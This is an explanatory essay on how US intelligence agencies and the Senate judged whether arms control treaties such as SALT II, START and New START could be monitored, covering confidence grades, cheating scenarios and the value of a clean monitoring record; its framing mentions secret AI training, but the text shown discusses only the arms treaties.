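# How US Intelligence Judged Whether Arms Treaties Could Be Monitored, and What That Means for Detecting Secret AI Training

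## Monitoring, verification and the Senate's part in treaties

An arms control treaty is an agreement between states to limit, reduce or give up certain weapons or weapons tests. A US president can negotiate and sign one, but ratification needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Since the late 1970s, senators deciding on a treaty have had a judgment from the US intelligence agencies of how well the agencies could tell whether the other side was keeping to each limit. The agencies grade their confidence in words such as "high" or "low", and senators have used these judgments both for and against treaties. People who now propose international limits on training large AI models need some idea of whether a government could train one in secret, and the arms treaties show how officials have answered similar questions before.

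Monitoring means collecting and analysing information about what another state is doing, which intelligence agencies do by, for instance, counting its missile silos on satellite photographs. Verification is a policy judgment that political leaders make from this monitoring, about whether the other state is complying and whether the United States would discover cheating in time to respond. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* makes the same distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a background paper for members of Congress, uses "verification" more broadly, for the whole process from the treaty's wording to the response to a breach, but it also describes the decision about whether a state has complied as political rather than technical.

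That step falls to politicians because the evidence rarely settles it. The treaty may be unclear about whether an activity is permitted, and analysts' information about the activity will usually have gaps that collecting more intelligence does not close. According to the Congressional Research Service, no treaty is "100% verifiable". Officials mostly try to estimate the risk of missing a militarily significant violation, meaning cheating large enough to change the military balance. That risk is much smaller than the risk of missing any breach at all.

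A finding of non-compliance is a government's conclusion that the other state has broken a particular obligation. The government must then decide whether to ask for an explanation in private, take the matter to a joint commission, build up its own forces, or leave the treaty.

A case from the 1970s shows that detecting a weapon does not settle whether it breaks an agreement. In SALT I, the first US–Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear weapons (1972), American negotiators thought they had stopped the Soviet Union from replacing light land-based missiles with heavy ones. The Soviet Union then fitted a much larger missile, the SS-19, into slightly enlarged silos that had held the older SS-11. American intelligence saw the new missile, although it had not foreseen that the silos could take it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States*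 (1979) described the move as having "circumvented" safeguards that the United States "thought it had obtained". The deployment was well established and unwelcome, but the agreed text gave Washington no clear violation to declare.

In its 1979 findings, the committee warned that the ability to detect violations would be of little use without the will to act on them. It credited American pressure in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint US–Soviet body for compliance questions, with halting an expansion of Soviet concealment. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, goes further and treats the parties' commitment to arms control as the main factor in whether compliance disputes get resolved.

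### Who does what

The intelligence agencies first write a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a formal joint judgment of how well they can monitor the treaty, including any dissents. Until 2005, the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), who headed both the CIA and the intelligence community, presented the estimate to the Senate and answered questions about it. The Director of National Intelligence now does this.

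The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examines the estimate on behalf of the other senators and reports on whether the agencies can monitor the treaty. The Senate created it in May 1976, too late to review SALT I. The committee later found that officials had for a time withheld intelligence about possible Soviet violations from colleagues who needed it, and that Congress had received no intelligence on SALT I monitoring because it had no committee to receive it.

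The Foreign Relations Committee has formal responsibility for treaties. It holds the main hearings and sends a resolution of ratification to the full Senate. The Armed Services Committee holds its own hearings on what a treaty would mean for US forces.

Most of this happens out of public view. For START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces, the Senate Intelligence Committee's staff read several hundred documents, including the estimate, and inspected US monitoring operations. The committee obtained written answers to more than a hundred formal questions and held closed hearings on 22 and 29 July 1992. Its classified report ran to more than 160 pages. The committee also released a short set of public findings, *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992), dated 29 September, two days before the Senate voted.

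Those findings show how a monitoring judgment became a verification judgment. Intelligence officials, including the DCI, had said, "we are confident that we can monitor most aspects of the Treaty well". The committee agreed, but told senators to expect less than high confidence in monitoring non-deployed mobile missiles (those in storage, production or repair and not on a launcher), the number of warheads actually on some missiles, and some of the rules on cruise missiles and the bombers that carry them. Administration officials knew about the same gaps and still called the treaty as a whole "effectively verifiable", a phrase with a contested history, for reasons that had little to do with satellites. They thought Russia, less than a year after the Soviet collapse, was neither able nor inclined to cheat, and the Joint Staff, which works for the heads of the armed services, rated the military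 risk from the gaps as low.

So the policy judgment could be firmer than the intelligence judgment under it, because it also depended on motive and stakes. The committee accepted this, but noted that the same gaps would have worried it much more had the Soviet Union still been united and aggressive. The Joint Chiefs had declined to say how many hidden missiles would be militarily significant, and the committee would have liked that number before the agencies published their scenarios for how the other side might cheat. The committee seems right, because without a threshold it is hard to judge whether an uncertainty is tolerable, and officials can instead claim that cheating would not be worthwhile.

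For New START, START's successor, the process took about seven months. The Senate received the treaty on 13 May 2010, and the Intelligence Committee received the estimate on 30 June. The committee held a hearing on it in July and followed up with more than 70 written questions, according to *New START Treaty* (2010), a speech its chair, Dianne Feinstein, gave on the Senate floor in support of ratification. The Foreign Relations Committee met in closed session with intelligence officials on 14 July, in addition to holding public hearings. Its October report, *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2010), included the other two committees' views as well as its own.

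The prospect of Senate review also affects negotiations. Feinstein recalled visiting the negotiators in Geneva in late 2009 and telling the Russian ambassador that she would have to assure the Senate that the monitoring provisions were good enough. After the Senate votes, the policy judgment returns to the president. In the White House's *Message to the Senate on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2011), Barack Obama certified that US satellites and other means, together with the treaty's own provisions, were sufficient for "effective monitoring" of Russian compliance and for timely warning if Russia prepared to break out of the limits.

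A committee chairman can also stall a treaty. Jesse Helms, who chaired Foreign Relations in the late 1990s, refused for about two years to act on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, as AIP's *Vote Scheduled on Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) reported. Then the majority leader, Trent Lott, who opposed the treaty, scheduled a vote on short notice. The White House objected, and its spokesman pointed out that an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the floor.

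### The means of monitoring

**National technical means** are a state's own satellites, radars, seismic stations and signals interception, which it operates from outside the other side's territory and would operate even without a treaty. In treaties since 1972, the two sides have promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or conceal things from them in ways that impede verification.

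**On-site inspection** is a visit by one party's inspectors to the other's facilities under treaty rules. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was the first to bring it to US and Soviet territory on a large scale, and inspectors from the two countries carried out more than 200 inspections in the summer and autumn of 1988, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website.

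**Data exchange** requires each side to give the other a list of the weapons the treaty covers, with their numbers, types and locations, and to notify the other when those weapons move. Inspectors can then check the declarations instead of searching the whole country. In New START's first 11 months, the Congressional Research Service counted more than 1,700 notifications but only 33 inspections.

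Telemetry is the data a missile transmits by radio during a test flight. Anyone who can read it can work out, for example, how many warheads the missile could carry, so the rules on encrypting it matter. SALT II banned encryption only where it would impede verification and let the testing state decide when that was. START banned nearly all encryption and required the two sides to exchange tapes. New START counts the warheads actually on each missile, so verifying it depends less on telemetry. It provides for up to five telemetry exchanges a year, if both sides agree.

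None of these does much alone. A satellite cannot see through a roof, so the INF Treaty let the United States ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of shelters for its longer-range mobile missiles, which the treaty did not ban, and leave the missiles in view for up to six hours. Satellites also cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. In September 1990 the Soviet Union declared that each of its SS-N-18 submarine missiles carried only three, and the DCI acknowledged that US intelligence could not tell whether this was true. START provided for ten warhead inspections a year, which the Intelligence Committee expected to help, over time, at least with missiles in silos. The available means of verification have sometimes limited what a treaty covers. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of the early 1960s did not cover underground nuclear tests, partly because Washington and Moscow could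 not agree on how many inspections a wider ban would need.

### Five treaties and their votes

| Treaty | What it limited | Reached the Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II (signed 1979) | Numbers of US and Soviet long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, and some changes to the weapons themselves | 22 June 1979 | No vote |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of about 300 to 3,400 miles | 25 January 1988 | Approved 93–5 on 27 May 1988 |
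| START (1991) | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers for each side | November 1991 | Approved 93–6 on 1 October 1992 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | Banned all nuclear test explosions | September 1997 | Rejected 48–51, with one senator answering "present", on 13 October 1999 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, for each side | 13 May 2010 | Approved 71–26 on 22 December 2010 |

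The Senate Intelligence Committee reported its findings on monitoring SALT II in October 1979, but the Senate never voted on the treaty. Jimmy Carter had sent it to the Senate four days after signing it in Vienna. On 3 January 1980, about a week after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, he asked the majority leader to delay consideration of it.

The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* noted that the INF Treaty was the first superpower nuclear accord the Senate had approved since 1972. START passed almost as easily, although senators had just read that intelligence agencies' ability to monitor non-deployed mobile missiles was "questionable".

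The two-thirds rule matters when senators are divided. All 100 senators were present for the test ban vote, so the treaty needed 67 votes, and it got 48. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing* called it the first major international treaty the Senate had rejected in nearly 80 years. New START needed 65 of the 97 votes cast and got 71.

New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. In September 2025, the Kremlin had offered to keep to the treaty's main numerical limits for another year, but without verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Donald Trump told a journalist the offer sounded like a good idea, then apparently never replied to it. No treaty now gives American inspectors access to Russia's long-range nuclear forces.

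## How a monitoring estimate is put together

The most explicit public account of a monitoring estimate is in the findings on START that the Senate Intelligence Committee released in 1992. The committee described the agencies' NIE without reproducing it, and was pleased that the drafters had set out plainly where agencies disagreed. Its findings show most of the steps. The agencies divide the treaty into separate monitoring tasks. They ask what they can observe if the other side keeps behaving as it does now, and what they can observe if its behaviour changes. They also work through ways it might cheat. Then they grade each task and judge the treaty as a whole. The committee explained some of these steps more fully in its 1979 findings on SALT II.

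### Dividing the treaty into tasks

START capped warheads at 6,000 and set lower limits within that total, including 1,540 warheads on 154 heavy land-based missiles and 1,100 on mobile land-based missiles. Analysts cannot observe a total of 6,000 warheads, so they have to break the limit into tasks such as observing silos, submarines, airfields and missile tests.

A treaty's counting rules can determine how hard it is to monitor. Under START, each type of missile counted as carrying a set number of warheads, which the parties took from its flight tests or from a list agreed with the treaty. The agencies had high confidence that they could monitor this credited number. The treaty's telemetry rules helped a good deal, because analysts reading a missile's test data can tell when it releases a warhead or simulates releasing one. But the committee concluded that US intelligence "alone cannot reliably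 monitor" how many warheads a particular missile was carrying in its silo or submarine. The agencies could therefore be confident that Russia was within the limit of 6,000 credited warheads and still be unsure how many its missiles actually carried.

Similarly, the agencies expected to count bombers with high confidence, but they had much less confidence about the range and arming of air-launched cruise missiles, or how many of them a bomber carried.

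Some of the weak grades came from American choices. The United States relied more on bombers than Russia did, and it did not want intrusive inspection of its own. It had also pressed for the right to station inspectors permanently at the gates of factories making solid-fuel rocket motors, and to have every motor accounted for. The Soviet side resisted, and Washington eventually dropped the demand in return for concessions on the American B-1 and B-2 bombers. Gate monitoring then applied only to plants that did final assembly of mobile missiles. Linton Brooks, the chief US negotiator, acknowledged to the committee that the earlier American proposal would have given more confidence that nobody was making or storing extra mobile missiles at undeclared sites.

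### Current practices and changed practices

For each task, analysts start with what they can see if the other side does not change its practices. The committee wrote that the agencies could monitor the overall number of deployed silo missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers "with virtual certainty under current practices". The last three words make this judgment conditional on Russia keeping its missiles and aircraft in the kinds of places, and operating them in the ways, that American analysts already know. In its public START findings, the committee did not attach this condition to any other task, although it presumably applies to several.

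Changed practices are steps, legal or not, by which the monitored state could become harder to observe. In 1979 the Senate Intelligence Committee distinguished changes that SALT II would permit from deliberate concealment, which would be a serious violation. It warned that even the permitted changes might lower confidence in counting weapons, and that several of them together could greatly complicate the monitoring of limits on the weapons' capabilities.

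START left room for this because its ban on concealment did not cover "cover or concealment practices" at missile bases, or the use of shelters that protect weapons from the weather. The negotiators had not defined "concealment measures" or "concealment practices", and the committee could not tell exactly which activities the treaty allowed. Another possible change had a commercial motive. Russia and Ukraine were both interested in turning long-range missiles into space launchers, and the committee thought launchers built from mobile missiles could make monitoring harder even if nobody intended to cheat.

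The committee did not publish a second set of grades for changed practices, but it did report two related judgments. The agencies said they had an excellent ability to detect and correctly interpret attempts to misrepresent the technical characteristics of missiles limited by START, and a high ability to do the same for attempts to restore converted or eliminated launchers.

### Cheating scenarios

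A cheating scenario describes what the other side would build, where it would hide it and what it would gain. In 1979 the committee recommended that technical experts from outside the intelligence agencies write such scenarios. It wanted these experts to be told about as much about American sources and methods as the Soviet Union probably knew. The committee did not explain why it wanted outsiders, but people who run a monitoring system may find it easier to imagine the kinds of cheating that the system would catch.

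Analysts would then draw "warning signs" from each scenario, meaning events that should alert them. The committee made the proposal after two surprises under SALT I. The Soviet Union fitted the SS-19 missile into enlarged silos, and the SS-N-8, a submarine missile, had a longer range than the agencies had expected. American negotiators had let the Soviet Union have more missile submarines than the United States because they thought geography put the Soviet ones at a disadvantage, and the longer range reduced that disadvantage.

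By 1992 the agencies were writing cheating scenarios themselves. The DCI and the committee worried most about the secret production and deployment of mobile missiles along with their launchers. Other scenarios involved "uploading", in which a party could declare that a missile carried fewer warheads than the treaty would otherwise have credited to it, and later put more back on. The committee noted that these scenarios differed in how feasible they were, how much a cheater would gain, and how likely the United States was to detect them. The Joint Staff judged that Russia had little reason to try uploading because, given American forces, it would gain little extra military benefit.

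The committee complained that the Joint Chiefs had not first taken this step of saying what types and levels of cheating would matter. The chance of detection depends on the size of the violation. An analyst may have little chance of finding five hidden missiles but a good chance of finding five hundred, so nobody can say how likely the agencies are to detect cheating until someone specifies the amount. Setting that amount early also makes it harder for officials to choose a threshold because it matches what the agencies can detect.

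The Chiefs had judged Russia's motives instead of giving a number. The committee pointed out that a country may break a treaty for reasons that have little to do with what Americans consider rational military planning.

### Grades and the overall judgment

The public findings contain a wide range of wording.

| Monitoring task under START | Wording in the 1992 findings |
|---|---|
| Number of deployed silo missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers | "virtual certainty", under current practices |
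| Number of deployed rail- and road-mobile missiles | agencies believe they can monitor it "adequately" |
| Warheads credited to each type of missile | high confidence |
| Conversion or elimination of silo and submarine launchers and bombers | high confidence |
| Range and arming of air-launched cruise missiles | "relatively low levels" of confidence |
| Non-deployed mobile missiles | overall ability "questionable" |
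| Soviet figures for all non-deployed missiles | "neither confirm nor refute" |

These phrases measure different things. "High confidence" describes the agencies' ability to do a task, while "adequately" also implies a view about how much ability is enough. "Neither confirm nor refute" is weaker than a low rating, because it means the evidence did not help the agencies decide whether the Soviet figures were true.

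The DCI also thought it possible that the Soviet Union had stored some undeclared missiles at sites the agencies had not identified, but he judged that it had not run a large programme to store "several hundred or more". That judgment set an upper bound and did not rule out a few hidden missiles or several dozen. Even 300 extra missiles would have equalled nearly a fifth of the 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers that START allowed, although they could not all have been ready to fire without launchers.

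An agency can estimate the maximum size of a stockpile that it cannot count, probably because a large secret programme needs more factory output, storage sites, transport and people than a small one, and each gives analysts another chance to notice something. By the time the Senate considered the INF Treaty, the agencies had already argued over how many SS-20 missiles the Soviet Union might be hiding.

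The overall judgment that the agencies could monitor "most aspects" of START well refers to the number of tasks, not their average grade. A cheater would probably look for the tasks with weak grades. David Boren, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the Senate on 18 September 1992 that the committee had voted unanimously to issue its findings. He also invited senators to read the longer classified version in the committee's offices.

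### What the words measure

In its 1979 findings the committee used four grades: high, high-moderate, moderate and low. It did not attach percentages to them. According to a footnote, the grades refer to monitoring uncertainty, "in terms of quantitative measures or probabilities of detection", and do not suggest how much the uncertainty would matter militarily. Even a small error in monitoring a limit graded "high" may therefore matter more than a violation of one graded "low".

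The footnote covers two quantities. One is the margin of error on a count, as when analysts estimate 300 missiles, give or take ten. The other is the chance that they would notice a violation if one occurred. A count can have a narrow margin and still leave out every missile kept where nobody has thought to look.

Even when a word clearly refers to a probability, readers may take it to mean very different things. Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the early NIEs, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951 an estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the drafters had in mind. Kent said about 65-to-35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had read the phrase as much less alarming. Kent then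 asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20-to-80 to 80-to-20.

He and a colleague tried to set a standard vocabulary. Their first chart had 11 grades, but they soon dropped it because it drew finer distinctions than the evidence could support, and they settled on five. Some colleagues admired the chart, others laughed at it, and a group he called the "poets" argued that such definitions gave language a false precision. He gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. David Wark surveyed the same problem in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found general agreement on what "probable" meant, but much disagreement about other expressions.

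The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) now sets a common seven-grade scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015).

| Expression | Kent's chart | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | no separate grade | 80–95% |
| Likely, probable | 63–87% | 55–80% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely, probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% |
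| Very unlikely | no separate grade | 5–20% |
| Almost no chance | 2–12% | 1–5% |

Directive 203 also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that an event has happened or will happen. Confidence is how much analysts trust the basis for their judgment, which may depend on the amount and quality of their sources, their reasoning and their knowledge of the subject. Analysts must not state both in the same sentence. For example, an analyst could write that secret missile production is unlikely, then say in a separate sentence that she has low confidence in this judgment because she has few sources. ODNI gives percentages for likelihood but not for confidence.

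The modern meaning of "high confidence" differs from the one in the 1979 footnote, where it described how well the agencies could count something or how likely they were to detect a violation. Under either meaning, "high monitoring confidence" does not mean that the other side is probably complying, because that also depends on how likely it was to cheat to begin with.

The 1992 testimony is hard to interpret because its terms for probability were undefined. The DCI judged it "unlikely" that authorities in the former Soviet states would try to get round START to keep some strategic capability. In Kent's usage, "unlikely" means about a one-in-four chance, and under Directive 203 it means 20 to 45%. Kent also hoped that writers would use "we judge" to mean "probably", or about 75%. On that reading, the DCI's upper bound on hidden missiles had roughly a one-in-four chance of being wrong. He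 may well have meant something much firmer, since Kent's chart was not binding and Directive 203 did not yet exist, but we can't tell from his words alone. His remark that undeclared missiles were "possible" is easier to interpret, because it fits Kent's advice to keep that word for important matters on which an analyst cannot give odds.

### What "nothing was seen" is worth

Suppose the agencies monitor a treaty for some time and find no violation. How much this should reassure anyone depends on the probability assigned to cheating before monitoring began, p, and the probability that monitoring would detect cheating if it took place, d. For simplicity, assume for now that the agencies never raise a false alarm.

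There are two ways to see nothing. The other side may be complying, which has probability 1 − p. Or it may be cheating while the agencies miss it, which has probability p(1 − d). The probability that it is cheating, given that nobody has seen anything, is the share of the second case in the total:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If p is 20%, then 200 of 1,000 states cheat and 800 comply. If d is 0.9, the agencies catch 180 cheaters and miss 20. Those 20 are among the 820 states where the agencies detected nothing, so the probability that any one of those states is cheating is about 2%. If d is only 0.5, the agencies miss 100 cheaters and detect nothing in 900 states, so the probability rises to about 11%.

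| | d = 0.9 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| p = 20% | 2.4% | 11% | 18% |
| p = 50% | 9% | 33% | 47% |

When d is 0.1, a clean record hardly changes the probability. The table also shows that a low starting probability can lead to about the same result as good monitoring. With p at 5% and mediocre monitoring, the remaining probability is 2.6%, almost the same as with p at 20% and very good monitoring. Someone who knows only the final figure cannot tell which combination produced it.

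The formula is simple, but choosing d is hard. A violation of several hundred missiles and one of ten have different values of d, so each needs its own calculation. d also depends on how the cheater cheats. Suppose the agencies would detect one method nine times in ten and another one time in ten. If the cheater picks between them at random, d averages 0.5, and a starting probability of 20% falls to 11% when the agencies find nothing. If the cheater knows which method is safer and uses it, d is 0.1 and the probability falls only to 18%. This is why the committee wanted the writers of scenarios to know roughly what the Soviet Union knew.

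Monitoring for longer can help, as the committee expected with warhead inspections. If each year's monitoring had a 30% chance of exposing a continuing violation, a 20% starting probability of a violation would fall to about 15% after one quiet year and about 4% after five. This calculation assumes that each year's chance of detection is independent of the others. If the missiles sit in a building that nobody suspects, more years of searching elsewhere add no evidence.

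Allowing for false alarms changes the estimate little when monitoring has raised no alarm. If monitoring wrongly raises an alarm in 10% of cases where the other side complies, the 2.4% in the table becomes 2.7%. The effect is much larger when there is an alarm. With p at 20%, d at 0.9 and the same false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm reflects real cheating is about 69%, so almost one alarm in three would be mistaken. The agencies' ability to correctly interpret what they see, which they also rated in 1992, matters mainly because it affects how far an alarm can be trusted.

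### The low starting probability in 1992

The committee was open about how much its judgment on START depended on p. It called the reduced threat from the Soviet successor states "critical to the Committee's general confidence" in American monitoring. This is slightly confused under the definition in the committee's own 1979 footnote, because a friendlier Russia mostly lowers p, and a state's wish to cheat does not affect whether analysts would notice if it did.

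Some of the changes also affected d, because they made cheating harder to carry out and to hide. The DCI pointed to a more aggressive press and closer legislative oversight in the former Soviet states, both of which could expose a secret programme. Supply chains for strategic weapons also now crossed national borders, so a cheater would have needed help from people in more than one country.

The committee published no figures for p or d, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose d, the chance of detecting a modest stock of hidden mobile missiles, was 50%. If p was 5%, a clean record would lower it to 2.6%. If the Soviet Union had survived as a hostile power and p was 50%, the same monitoring with the same clean record would lower it only to 33%. This fits the committee's remark that a united and aggressive Soviet Union would have prompted "much more concern".

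The evidence for a low p was fairly strong on Russia's means to cheat on a large scale, since its economy was in decline and the old arms industry had split between countries. It was weaker on Russia's intentions. Officials acknowledged that the Soviet Union had exploited or broken earlier agreements, and they relied on Boris Yeltsin and the other new leaders having renounced confrontation. But the committee was "deeply concerned" about Russia's former, and perhaps continuing, biological weapons programme. It thought the programme might show that the military could break START against the wishes of civilian leaders, or with the support of some of them.

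A low p can also go out of date. START's reductions were to take seven years, and the DCI limited his doubts about Russia's ability to cheat to "the near term", or "perhaps" the life of the treaty. A new government in Moscow could have raised p without any change in what American satellites could detect. The committee identified some behaviour outside START that would help senators revise their view. It regarded Russia's cooperation on an existing treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and in stopping exports of sensitive nuclear and missile technology, as important indicators of whether Russia was a reliable partner.

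## SALT II: counting missiles after the loss of the Iranian stations

SALT II would have limited each side to 2,250 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers by 1982. It would also have allowed each side to introduce only one new type of land-based intercontinental missile, and an existing missile would have counted as new if its main dimensions or weight changed by more than 5%. American analysts therefore had to measure missiles as well as count launchers, and they were much better at counting.

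### Counting launchers and measuring missiles

The negotiators limited launchers because launchers are easy to see. Sidney Graybeal, a former US commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, explained the history in a secret Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, later published as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). In 1964 Washington proposed a freeze on missiles and other delivery vehicles. Moscow refused, and its official reason was that checking the freeze would have required extensive inspection of Soviet sites. About two years later the Americans turned to launchers, which satellites could monitor from outside the country. Unlike a silo, a missile can be moved into a warehouse, out of the satellites' view.

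The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979) explains what each monitoring instrument was used for. Two Ohio State University researchers who favoured the treaty wrote the paper for a mock Senate hearing. Satellite photographs showed new silos, missiles on their way to bases and submarines under construction, so they were useful for checking the limits on numbers. To learn a missile's weight and how much it could carry, analysts had to follow its test flights. Radars tracked the missile's path and acceleration, from which analysts inferred its size and shape. Receivers picked up its telemetry, including the rate at which its engines burned fuel, which helped analysts calculate its range, launch weight and throw-weight (the weight it could send to a target).

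The Ohio researchers thought the Soviet Union could hardly hide an entirely new missile, because it would have to conceal development, testing, production and deployment. They calculated that even if the United States had only a 50% chance of noticing each stage, its chance of missing all four would be about 6% (0.5⁴). This assumes that the chances of detection are independent, but one good method of concealment might hide several stages. The calculation also covers only new missiles, which are easier to monitor than modified ones. A modified missile would fly from a known test range, and the argument would be about whether it had grown by 4% or 6%.

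### What the United States lost in Iran

The CIA had two listening posts in Iran, close to the Soviet border, that together with satellites had monitored most Soviet missile tests. Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979) reported that the data gave analysts a missile's length, diameter and launch weight, which they would need to apply the 5% rule. The United States lost both posts early in 1979, after the Shah fell. It still had radars in Turkey, farther from the test sites, and satellites that could intercept some telemetry.

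In mid-April the DCI, Admiral Stansfield Turner, said publicly that the loss had impaired the American ability to detect cheating, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. spy eyes blinkered by loss of Iran posts*. He had already briefed senators in closed session, and within days the newspapers had his main estimate, that the United States could not fully make up for the posts until 1984. The defense secretary, Harold Brown, replied in a statement on 17 April, printed in the New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979). He did not dispute the 1984 date for full recovery, but he thought the United States could recover enough capability to verify the treaty in about a year.

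| Speaker | Full replacement of the posts | Enough to verify SALT II |
|---|---|---|
| Turner, in closed session, according to leaks | 1984 | took no public position |
| Brown, 17 April | 1983 or 1984 | about a year |
| Brown, on television the next day | no change | from the moment of ratification |
| CIA spokesman | five years | about a year |
| Senator Jake Garn, an opponent of the treaty | 1984 at the earliest | impossible for the time being |

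The CIA spokesman explained that much of what the posts had collected had no bearing on the treaty. The posts had gathered general military intelligence, and SALT II limited only some features of Soviet missiles.

Brown's second argument explains how he could promise verification from the moment of ratification even though the equipment would take a year. Each new or modified Soviet missile would need about 20 test flights over several years. American instruments might miss some flights and lose some data from others, but analysts would judge the missile on the whole series, so a one-year gap would not be decisive.

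The argument works for random errors, which shrink with the square root of the number of measurements. If one flight gave a missile's launch weight to within 10%, the average of 16 flights would give it to within about 2.5%. Averaging does not reduce an error that recurs on every flight. If the lost posts had been the only good source for some quantity, more flights would not have helped.

*Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, an article critical of the SALT record, raised a related difficulty. American estimates of the volume of existing Soviet missiles were reportedly uncertain by about 10%, but analysts would be looking for a change of only 5%. This uncertainty matters less if the same instruments measure the old missile and the new one, because an error common to both partly cancels when analysts compare them. Losing the posts in Iran reduced this benefit, because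 analysts had used them to help measure the old missiles and would have to measure the new ones without them.

Turner's conduct annoyed the White House more than his estimate did, since Brown had confirmed the estimate. Burt (1979), in *U.S. Says Arms Talks Have Now Resolved Virtually All Issues*, reported for the New York Times that Turner had refused to tell journalists whether the treaty could be verified. He called that a "political question" and said he would judge only how well the agencies could monitor particular provisions. Presidential aides thought he defined his job too narrowly. Some officials partly blamed him for the controversy because he had reportedly vetoed spending on satellites that could have replaced the posts.

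Graybeal, who had spent years at the CIA, disagreed. He told the Foreign Relations Committee that if the agency became known as either for or against SALT, nobody would believe its monitoring judgments, and he thought Turner had handled this very well. He seems right, since Brown and Garn drew opposite conclusions about the treaty from the same 1984 date and neither suggested that Turner had slanted it.

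The question of telemetry did not go away. In July Brown told the Foreign Relations Committee that it was "inconceivable" to him that the Soviet Union could develop, test and deploy a new intercontinental missile without American detection. John Glenn, a former astronaut and an Ohio Democrat whom many colleagues followed on verification, was not satisfied. He told Time that Brown played down telemetry while analysts called it "key". He considered three additions to the Senate's resolution:

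- a request that Moscow stop encrypting telemetry;
- a duty on the administration to tell Congress whenever it raised possible cheating in the Standing Consultative Commission;
- a requirement that Moscow give advance notice of every test of an intercontinental missile, so that American ships, aircraft and satellites could be in position.

Advance notice would have done the most to make up for the lost posts. But it would have required a new Soviet commitment, which meant reopening the negotiations. State Department aides expected Moscow to refuse.

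### What the SALT I record showed

Senators could also draw on seven years of monitoring under SALT I. A State Department report of July 1979, which the Foreign Relations Committee printed with its September hearing, reviewed the compliance questions one by one. Several had innocent explanations or were resolved acceptably. In 1973 American analysts noticed silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases, which would have broken the agreement if they were meant for missiles. The Soviet side said they were for launch control, further intelligence supported this, and Washington closed the matter in 1977. Press articles accused the Soviet Union of blinding American satellites with something like a laser, but analysts had traced the events to large fires along broken gas pipelines.

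Other cases were less clear. In 1973 and 1974 a Soviet air defence radar appeared to be tracking ballistic missiles in flight, which might have been a first step towards a banned missile defence. Washington asked about it, Moscow denied any violation, and the activity stopped soon after. Soviet concealment of weapons programmes grew substantially in 1974 and stopped growing by early 1975. According to the State Department, the concealment had not yet prevented the United States from checking compliance, but officials had feared that it would if it kept growing.

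Even US counts of launchers could be wrong. SALT I required the Soviet Union to scrap old launchers once its new submarines took it beyond 740 submarine launchers. In 1975 US intelligence expected Moscow to report six launchers above that number, but it reported 23 above. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the senators that his colleagues had known of one submarine that might have started sea trials, and that they later confirmed the Soviet figure. The excess was not a breach, because the Soviet Union had already begun dismantling 34 old launchers. The next year it fell behind schedule in dismantling 41 launchers, and admitted this before the Americans could raise it. Graybeal called this the only clear violation he knew of.

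The SS-19, the large missile that the Soviet Union had fitted into slightly enlarged silos, was the most damaging case and strong evidence for anyone worried about the 5% rule. The US had not foreseen the missile and was also slow to raise it. It first flew in April 1973, but Washington did not bring it up in the Commission until early 1975. McCrory said analysts needed time after the first tests to establish its volume precisely, and Graybeal added that officials had also argued over how to approach the problem. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* put the technical work alone at more than two years, at a time when analysts still had the Iranian posts and Soviet encryption was less widespread.

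The American negotiators also bore some responsibility, because they had failed to get Moscow to agree on what made a missile "heavy". On the last day of the SALT I talks, the United States announced its own definition. The Soviet side never accepted it, so the SS-19 violated only the American statement, not the agreement. In SALT II, the two governments agreed to define a heavy missile by its launch weight and throw-weight. This made it clearer what counted as a violation, but it also made American verification depend more on the kind of measurements the Iranian posts had supplied.

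Graybeal thought treaty language could be too precise, and he approved of leaving the SALT II rule on encrypted telemetry vague. A list of the exact data the Americans needed would have shown Moscow which signals they could read, and might have invited it to hide everything else. But the vague rule meant the two sides would have to argue about particular cases later without an agreed test.

### Turner's letter and the committee's grades

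Turner gave his public conclusion in a letter of 1 August (CIA, 1979) to Frank Church, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, which Church could use as he saw fit. He wrote that over the life of the treaty the agencies could monitor most of the limits well enough to be confident that Moscow would not gain much strategically by breaking them. For the other limits, he believed Moscow would weigh the risks against the gains and find cheating unattractive.

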